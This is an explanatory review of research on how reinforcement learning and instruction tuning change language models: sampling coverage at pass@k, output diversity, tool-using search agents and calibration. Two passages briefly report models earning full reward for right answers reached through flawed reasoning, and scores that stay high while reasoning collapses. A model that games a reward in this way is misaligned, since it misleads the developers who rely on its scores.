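Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems on a test and never solves the others. A second model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model leads 50% to 10%. The second model takes the lead at the seventh attempt, and with 16 attempts its score is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, while the first is still at 50%.

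If real models behave this way, training can raise the score on one attempt without extending the set of problems a model can solve.

### Where base models overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For maths, they tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, with no solved examples, and 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

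The trained models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

One of their training runs shows when the losses occur. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500. The scores are in per cent.

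| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the competition problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. Three of the five alternatives to GRPO that Yue and colleagues tried avoided even the early loss. After what seems to be a similar amount of training, they ended 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at pass@256, which is too little to count as a gain.

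Sampling at a higher temperature restores some of the variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as uncertain as the base model's, its score over many attempts improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The token replacement described in the previous section keeps more coverage than the trained model does at 256 attempts. Greater variety probably also helped the base models in the pass@20 comparison by Munjal and colleagues.

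### Right answers from faulty reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Models don't guess like this, but pass@k still counts a faulty solution as correct if it happens to end in the right number.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems that the base model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems whose answers were easy to guess, five of six did.

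However, hand checks can miss errors. One AIME solution printed as an example of correct reasoning contains two addition errors. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Because it subtracts one total from the other, the errors cancel and it reaches the right answer of 73.

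*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The formula is otherwise that of pass@k. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses give the right answer, but only one of those 10 has correct reasoning. Pass@100 is then about 65%, while CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

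The researchers compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each solution several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

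The other three benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model soon found sound solutions too, so the gap between the models was small. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics questions with free-form answers, while DAPO's training data consisted of maths problems with whole-number answers.

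They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of responses use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time. In a large GRPO group, sound responses then get an average advantage of about +1.0 and faulty ones about −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more common. However, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

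Lucky answers therefore explain part of the base model's apparent advantage on AIME, but probably not all of the advantage that Yue and colleagues found. They saw the same crossover on coding problems, where luck helps much less because a program has to pass a set of tests. The starting models for code had already had some tuning, so that result shows the effect of further training. The CoT-Pass@K result also comes from a single pair of models, and the checker is itself a trained reasoning model, so it may favour the style of such models.

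### Problems gained and problems lost

An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. One was ProRL-1.5B-v2, which NVIDIA researchers trained from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using unusually long reinforcement learning. Of 3,404 questions, the trained and starting models both solved 2,388 at least once. The trained model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

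Some of these differences are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts may or may not succeed within a given budget. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here losses were 3.6 times as common. Losses also exceeded gains in the other seven models that Wu and colleagues tested, though sometimes by a small margin, as with one 14-billion-parameter model that had 16 gains and 23 losses.

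The pattern varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% by 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including one based on visual puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

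Supervised tuning did better than reinforcement learning when many attempts were allowed. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each method and tested both versions on Minerva. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 40.8% with one attempt and 55.2% with 256. After supervised tuning, it scored 36.0% with one attempt and 66.9% with 256. The base model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts.

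*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual training recipe mostly trains on problems that no longer affect pass@k when k is large. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts its pass@256 from 23% to 40%, but raising it from 12.5% to 100% adds nothing measurable, because 256 attempts would almost certainly have solved the problem anyway. Training still updates the model on a problem it solves once in eight attempts, and those updates concentrate its probability on fewer solutions.

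They overstate how sharp this cut-off is. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem will occasionally solve it in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on that problem is only about 72%, so pass@256 can still improve. But their experiments support the general point. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

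A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from those problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1, which can push the model away from its failed approaches. Another remedy is to help the model succeed once. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving the model small hints from a stronger one on problems slightly too hard for it, which expanded the set of problems it could solve.

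Narrowing may also depend on the model and the length of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter base model, found that pass@1024 rose at first during early training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Training first increased the number of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts, then only made it more reliable at solving them.

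### Combining known skills

Reinforcement learning could also increase the number of problems a model can solve by teaching it to combine skills it already has. A model that can reverse a word and can double its letters may still fail when it has to do both in sequence. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this idea on a controlled set of artificial tasks in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). According to *Select and Improve* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has separately.

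Later experiments suggest that the model needs some practice combining skills. *Select and Improve* describes chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the earlier supervised tuning included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer ones. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure. Models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases could not solve problems that needed both.

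Training on combined problems gives better results than training on single ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing maths problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These averages are for single attempts, so they don't rule out that the models could have solved the chains before this training if allowed more attempts.

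*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a target of 26, one solution is (2 × 3) + (4 × 5). After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than they had trained on and use arrangements of operations absent from their training. They learned balanced expressions, like the one above, before deeply nested ones, and some nested forms remained difficult.

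On long tasks, where errors compound, the distinction between reliability and new ability becomes less clear. At 80% accuracy per step, a model would finish 50 independent steps without an error about once in 70,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 0.4%. If training raises the accuracy to 98%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a task that was practically out of reach. Most of the benchmarks in the pass@k debate have much shorter solutions, so they might not show this kind of gain.

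### Measuring the narrowing directly

On maths problems, it is hard to separate a loss of variety from a change in skill. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this by asking models for random answers in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They made 200 separate requests for each set of proportions and measured the error by the total variation distance,

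TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of requests in which the model gave answer i and qᵢ is the share it should have had. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no answers in common. A model that always answers A in this example has a distance of ½(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3.

When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of requests. Yet it could describe the right proportions almost perfectly when asked for the whole distribution in one response.

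The OLMo 2 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, show how the error grows:

| Stage | Average distance over five tasks | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| Supervised tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

The base model was already a poor sampler, with an error above the roughly 0.05 that a perfect sampler would average from chance variation in 200 draws. Supervised tuning and DPO added more error than reinforcement learning did, but, as with other stage-by-stage scores, these increases don't show how much each kind of training would add by itself. Supervised tuning can have a large effect even without a later stage. Mistral-7B's official tuned version, which had no RLHF according to public descriptions, had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model.

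Extra training does not always cause this. Qwen2.5-Coder is a Qwen2.5 base model pretrained further on trillions of tokens without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruct version of the same base model had a distance of 0.540.

These tests measure variety in short, arbitrary choices, so a larger error does not by itself mean that a model solves fewer problems. But the final answers to maths problems do become more alike with training. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem from DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model. Training raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.3% and lowered the entropy of the final answers from 1.61 to 0.61, roughly equivalent to going from five equally common answers to two. The average uncertainty at each token rose over the same training, so a model can vary its wording more while giving fewer distinct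 answers.

### Training the variety back

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried to reverse the narrowing. They trained 12 models, nearly all already tuned, to produce random numbers from 24 kinds of probability distribution. Soft-target training gave the model the correct probability of every possible next token, while hard-target training gave it numbers drawn from the distribution to imitate.

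On 12 kinds of distribution not in the training data, both methods typically cut the error by a factor of two to four. The effect extended to ordinary requests. When asked for a day of the week, Qwen3-14B had answered "Wednesday" 80% of the time, and afterwards its most common answer came up about 40% of the time.

The cost appeared in arithmetic. These are average GSM8K scores across the 12 models, estimated from 100 problems, in per cent:

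| Scoring | Before | Soft-target training | Hard-target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (answer in the required format) | 49.4 | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Flexible | 64.5 | 52.9 | 55.1 |

The loss under soft-target training is 17.3 points with strict scoring but 11.6 with flexible scoring, so format errors explain some of it. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the models also learned to answer briefly, because every training example was a number with no reasoning. If so, mixing in some worked solutions might prevent much of the loss. The researchers tested GSM8K with greedy decoding only, so we don't know whether the added variety would help over many attempts.

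### Choosing for one answer or many

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer, such as a programmer with thorough tests or a mathematician with a proof checker. They should compare models, including the base model and earlier tuned checkpoints, at the number of attempts they can check. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the checkpoint from step 150 was a better choice than the final one for someone who could check 256 attempts, and it was only slightly worse on the first attempt.

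Splitting the attempts between two models can also help. In the test by Wu and colleagues, ProRL solved 2,436 questions and its starting model solved 2,563, but together they solved 2,611. That total took twice as many attempts as either model used alone, so a fair trial would divide a fixed number of attempts between them.

The checker has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If a model is right in 10% of attempts, about 85% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right in 0.5% of attempts, only about 20% of them are correct. Most of the extra coverage at a large k comes from problems with success rates this low.

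Voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of its attempts and makes the same mistake in 20%, more votes make the mistake more likely to win. The second model in the invented pair could therefore have a pass@16 of 81% and still choose the wrong answer in most votes. Voting also doesn't help a model that always gives the same answer, so the useful comparison is accuracy after the vote, with the same number of votes for each model.

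Pass@1 is the relevant score when the user will see only one answer or when an agent's first action can't be undone. In these cases, reinforcement learning is usually worth the loss of variety. In the run by Yue and colleagues, it nearly tripled first-attempt accuracy on new competition problems. Pass@256 fell, but that doesn't affect a user who never asks for a second attempt.

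## Multi-hop questions, search and tool use

A multi-hop question requires several facts, and the second lookup often depends on the result of the first. Tuning can teach a model to split up such a question, search for each fact and give a short answer. It helps less when the model lacks a fact, since that fact has to come from pretraining or from a document.

### One question, step by step

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, give the example of a question about Curious, a women's fragrance by a singer. In which city and state was the singer born? A model that can search needs four steps:

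1. It splits the question into two: who is the singer, and where was she born? A model that skips this step may search for the whole question at once and answer from whatever comes back.
2. It finds the bridging fact, which is that the singer is Britney Spears. A model that Jin, Zeng and colleagues had trained without a search engine guessed Beyoncé instead.
3. It uses that fact to search for Spears's birthplace, McComb in Mississippi. If this step fails, the output has the right singer but the wrong town, or gives the singer's name as the final answer.
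4. It gives the answer in the required form, "McComb, Mississippi". An exact-match grader would reject a full sentence.

The model that guessed Beyoncé answered "Houston", where Beyoncé was born. It had identified the wrong person but recalled her birthplace correctly. An evaluator who saw only the final answer could not tell this error from a failure at the third step.

Tuning is most likely to help with the first and last steps, because splitting a question and answering briefly are habits that a model can learn from examples or rewards. It can help with the second step by teaching the model to search instead of guessing.

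A model can score poorly just because of how it states its final answer. Across seven question sets, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 13.4% when it answered directly and 1.5% when it wrote a chain of thought first. Many of its answers probably no longer matched the key exactly, since writing out its reasoning is unlikely to have destroyed nearly all of the model's knowledge.

A right answer doesn't prove that every step was correct, either. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho et al., 2024) uses the example of a question about the birth date of Louis XIV's father. If the documents contain only one date, a model can give it without working out who the father was. The paper therefore also tests models on the sub-questions. GPT-4 got all of them right in only 38.7% of cases, and Llama 3 70B in 33.4%.

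### Answering from supplied documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, so the model does not have to search. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RAG with further training. It uses over 10,000 multiple-choice questions, written by other models, about events of 2024, which happened after the tested models' pretraining data ended. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing would give 25%.

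| Model | No documents | With documents | Trained further on the event texts | Trained on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.6 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 27.8 | 67.2 | 32.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruct | 32.6 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 88.4 |

Instruction tuning added 4.8 points without documents, leaving the model not far above guessing, and 8.1 points with them. The pattern was similar on QASC, a set of science questions, where the instruct model's average lead grew from about 5 points to 11. Tuning seems to have helped this model use facts in its prompt more than it helped the model recall facts from memory.

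Model family made less difference here, with the two base models 1.8 points apart when given documents. But Yang and colleagues tested no tuned version of Mistral, so the evidence that tuning helps comes from a single pair of base and tuned models.

The last column has the highest scores, but it doesn't fairly compare training with retrieval, because its models were trained on questions drawn from the same event descriptions as the test questions and chose between the options through a new output layer. For the other columns, Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. None of the models had to write out any steps.

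In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) found the opposite when models wrote their own answers. They compared four base models with their tuned versions on two sets of mostly single-hop questions, and the base models usually scored higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent on one set, Natural Questions (NQ), with five documents in the prompt. The short format allowed 15 tokens. The long one allowed 200, asked for supporting evidence and included a solved example.

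| Model | Short: base | Short: tuned, no template | Short: tuned, with template | Long: base | Long: tuned, no template | Long: tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.22 | 19.21 | 0.45 | 34.09 | 32.16 | 8.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.08 | 22.57 | 18.10 | 36.59 | 30.84 | 11.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.66 | 31.67 | 27.45 | 36.83 | 33.58 | 24.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 21.95 | 20.08 | not tested | 23.85 | 20.91 | not tested |

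The format explains much of Llama 2's deficit. Without its chat template, the tuned version trailed the base model by 11 points in the short format and by 2 in the long one. With the template, it tended to open its answers with phrases such as "Based on the provided documents", which used up much of a 15-token limit. But the format's effect depends on the model family. Removing the template hardly changed Llama 3's deficit, and it moved Mistral's tuned version from ahead of its base model to behind it.

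The token limit can't explain why the templates still hurt performance in the long format, because the grader accepted any response that contained the right answer, and 200 tokens should leave room for it.

The instructions also put tuned models at a disadvantage, because all models were supposed to reply "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain the answer. Base models seldom did so and often answered correctly from memory, which counted as a success even though it broke the rule. When Cuconasu and colleagues removed the rule, the tuned models improved slightly but still trailed the base models.

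Tuning lowered Llama 2's accuracy when the model wrote short answers and raised it when researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters. The two experiments used different questions and possibly different tuned versions, so answer format may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Training a model to search

HotpotQA, a common test for search models, has questions that link two facts through a bridging entity and questions that compare two things. According to *Self-Critique Guided Iterative Reasoning for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025), 2WikiMultihopQA adds questions that combine the two types, and MuSiQue has questions that take two to four hops.

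Search-R1 trains a model on multi-hop questions by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a query between two search tags. A program then adds three Wikipedia passages to the text, and the model continues. It can take at most four actions, including answering, so it can search up to three times. It earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the answer key. Training ignores the tokens in the retrieved passages, because the model didn't write them.

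In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a related team (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for using the tags properly. For the 3B models, a wrong answer in the right format earned a reward of 0.2, and a right answer in the wrong format earned 0.8.

The table shows Qwen2.5 models' average accuracy, in per cent, over seven question sets. PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, judges a response with a second trained network instead of comparing it with others in a group.

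| Size and algorithm | Base, answer reward only | Instruct, answer reward only | Base, with format reward | Instruct, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 | 32.5 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 31.9 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 | 38.5 | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9 | 43.3 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2 | 44.6 | 49.1 | 47.1 |

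With only the answer reward, base and instruction-tuned models each won three of the six comparisons. At 7B, the base model led by 4.6 points with PPO and trailed by 4.6 with GRPO, so either result alone would suggest the wrong general conclusion about instruction tuning.

With the format reward, the base model scored higher in all six comparisons, although its lead at 14B with PPO was only 0.3 points. The 3B base models gained most, mainly on multi-hop questions. With PPO, their score rose from 4.9% to 15.0% on MuSiQue and from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle, a small multi-hop set, but only from 40.6% to 42.8% on NQ.

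A blog post, *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), suggests why, using search counts from retrained Search-R1 models. The 3B base models searched about once per question whether it needed one fact or several, and one search often finds only the first fact. Three of the four 3B instruct models made about 0.6 more searches per question when the question was multi-hop. All the 7B models also searched more on multi-hop questions, the base models by 0.6 to 0.8 searches and the instruct models by 0.8 to 0.9. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make it easier for a small model to learn to search more on multi-hop questions, while a larger base model can learn this from the reward alone.

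The search engine can matter as much as the starting model. When Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested one trained 7B base model on Bamboogle, it scored 42.4% with the search engine it was trained with and 56.0% with Google. Comparisons of base and instruct models should therefore use the same search engine.

### Why instruct models start ahead and base models catch up

In the Search-R1 training curves, instruct models start with a higher reward and improve faster, but base models end with a similar one. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, saw the same pattern with MultiSearch, in which the model sends three queries at a time and then writes down the useful findings. The instruct model led early in training, and the base model gradually caught up with or overtook it. The final averages over the seven sets were 42.2%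 for the base model and 41.6% for the instruct model at 3B, and 44.5% and 42.2% at 7B.

The most likely reason for the head start is that instruct models already follow formatting instructions. A query outside the search tags never reaches the search engine, so the model can't earn a reward for using the results. In the GRPO runs of Search-R1, the model made five attempts at each question. If 5% of attempts contain a valid search, only 23% of questions will produce at least one such attempt to learn from. If 60% of attempts contain one, 99% of questions will. Once training has made valid searches common, most of the benefit of the head start disappears.

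This explanation fits the results for a model that reasons well but follows instructions poorly. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to search, and it rarely called the search engine early in training. It finished at 34.4% with PPO and 10.0% with GRPO, compared with 43.4% and 42.0% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. But the distilled model came from a maths-specialised base model, so its reasoning training may not be the only reason it did worse.

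The reason base models sometimes finish ahead is less clear. Liu, Mao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model less adaptable to new multi-step tasks. Another possibility is that tuned models make less varied attempts, which would give reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to work with. Neither group tested these explanations, and some of the leads are small enough to be chance differences between training runs.

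Jin, Zeng and colleagues also didn't test the untrained base models with search prompts, because those models couldn't follow the instructions. Their results therefore show how well base models can perform after training, but not how well they could already search if given solved examples.

Training for too long can also hurt performance. In most of the blog post's runs, the models eventually stopped writing valid search tags and their scores crashed. The post reports each model at its best checkpoint, chosen by average score on the same six test sets, so the reported scores are somewhat inflated. Some answers were still correct after the reasoning had broken down, so a developer who watches only the score could miss the start of a collapse. One model wrote a jumble of words from many languages and fragments of code, then correctly named *Jewish Currents* as the progressive magazine in the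 question.

### More hops than in training

Practice on single-hop questions transfers poorly to multi-hop ones. Liu, Mao and colleagues trained the 3B instruct model on different question sets. These are average accuracies in per cent, with the multi-hop averages recalculated from the scores on the four sets:

| Training questions | Single-hop tests | Multi-hop tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop (NQ) | 49.9 | 19.7 |
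| Multi-hop (HotpotQA) | 45.4 | 31.4 |
| Both | 51.0 | 34.7 |

Leaving out the multi-hop questions lowered the single-hop score by about one point and the multi-hop score by 15. Even the model trained on both sets scored only 18.3% on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains, compared with 42.0% on HotpotQA. MuSiQue is also harder in other ways, and without a breakdown by number of hops, the scores don't show how much each extra hop lowers the score.

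Adding a hop to an existing question is a cleaner test. Schnitzler and colleagues changed their question to ask for the date three weeks after the birth of Louis XIV's father. He was born on 27 September 1601, so the answer is 18 October. The documents could stay the same, but the model had to calculate a date that none of them contained. The five models did well on the original questions and worse on the extended ones. However, the added step is a calculation, unlike the earlier hops, so the extended questions test arithmetic as well as the length of the chain.

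Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, kept the kind of step the same while varying the number of steps. In one of their seven tasks, a model tracks a state that flips back and forth over 10 to 50 actions by named people. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of actions grew, and in the 50-action version, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The simple compounding formula would miss this pattern because it gives every step the same risk.

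The models often seemed able to produce the right continuation. When Li, Li and colleagues switched off selected attention heads at the points where errors occurred, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over the seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. That required knowing where the errors were, but an automatic version that had to predict them gained 6.8 points. All four models were instruct models, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning makes long chains more or less reliable.

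### Longer tasks with tools

Four actions is few for an agent, which may make dozens of tool calls. Keeping to the call format matters more in longer runs, because each call is another chance to get it wrong. The effect of one mistake depends on the software around the model. Search-R1's program returns a message that the action was invalid and lets the model try again, so a bad call uses up one of the four actions but doesn't end the attempt. An agent without such a check could fail the whole task after one bad call.

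Later tuning can improve tool use considerably, as it did for the 8B Apertus 1.5 model, but the stage-by-stage scores for that model cover only the tuned checkpoints, not the base model.

Remembering earlier turns is a separate problem. A model that found Britney Spears's name three searches ago has to pick it out from pages of retrieved text. One remedy, used in MultiSearch, is to have the model write down what it finds. In a test without extra rewards for searching or note-taking, adding these notes raised the 3B instruct model's average from 38.6% to 39.7%. Its score on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 32.8% to 39.4%, but its score on MuSiQue fell from 16.3% to 15.2%.

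A model also has to learn when to stop using a tool, and rewarding only right answers may not teach this. In the blog post's experiments, models trained with a search engine that returned random passages stopped searching within about 150 steps, because the passages led to wrong answers. When the engine returned nothing, searching didn't help, but it didn't lower the reward either. In that setting, one 3B instruct model increased its searches to 4.5 per question before its training collapsed. Developers who want an agent to avoid useless calls therefore need to include a penalty for each call in the reward.

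None of these experiments compares a base model with its tuned version on the same long task with several tools. Such a comparison would need to count invalid calls, forgotten facts and wrong decisions separately, and to give the base model solved examples of the call format. Otherwise, the tuned model could score higher only because more of its calls were valid.

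## How tuning changes the match between confidence and accuracy

Alignment tuning can raise a model's accuracy while making its confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. This can cause problems on multi-step tasks, where the software around an agent may use confidence to determine whether to act, search again or ask the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that an overconfident mistake in one part of such a system passes directly into later steps.

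### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compute

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

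A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that assigned 62.5% confidence to all 200 answers would have an ECE of zero, because 125 of them are right, but a user could not tell which answers to check. The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.250, the model that always assigns 62.5% scores 0.234, and a model that assigns 70% to the first hundred answers and 55% to the second hundred scores 0.229.

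Some evaluators report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, a badly overconfident model can have a good AUROC, and its confidence can still help a user choose which answers to check first.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers get a confidence figure from a model in three main ways, and a result for one does not necessarily hold for the others.

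- **Token probability** is the probability that the network gives to the answer. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It is harder to use when the model could write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", because the probability is split between the wordings.
- **Agreement among samples** is the share of repeated attempts that give the most common answer. It works for answers of any length, but the model has to answer each question many times.
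- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "very high".

A model might give the letter B a probability of 95%, reach B in only 60% of its attempts when it reasons first, and say it is 80% sure. Most users see only the text, so stated confidence is the only one of these three measures they have.

### GPT-4 before and after tuning

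The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The report compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D with how often those letters were right. The two matched closely before tuning and much less well afterwards. Tuning changed these probabilities but had little effect on accuracy. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tested, the base model and the RLHF version scored about the same on average.

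Tuning improved accuracy on some questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF raised GPT-4's score considerably. OpenAI did not check whether the tuning data contained questions from that test.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but developers have seldom published this comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration rather than a full survey.

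### Why next-token training produces calibration

Pretraining does not explicitly train a model to report its confidence, so it is surprising that base models are calibrated at all. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that covers both whole answers and single-letter answers.

The researchers measure a model's confidence by how often its answers agree. The model answers each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers group the answers by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching isn't enough. If the largest group is 35 answers that mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and the model counts as right if Paris is correct.

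Suppose that a base model has 70% confidence on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. There is a simple correction. Whenever the confidence is 70%, scale down the probability of every answer in the largest group until the group totals 60%, and scale up the other answers from 30% to 40%. This affects the next-token loss in two ways:

- On the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, the loss rises by ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.154.
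- On the other 40%, it falls by ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.288.

The average change in loss is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288, or −0.023. The model predicts text better after the correction, so training that minimises this loss should already have made this correction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

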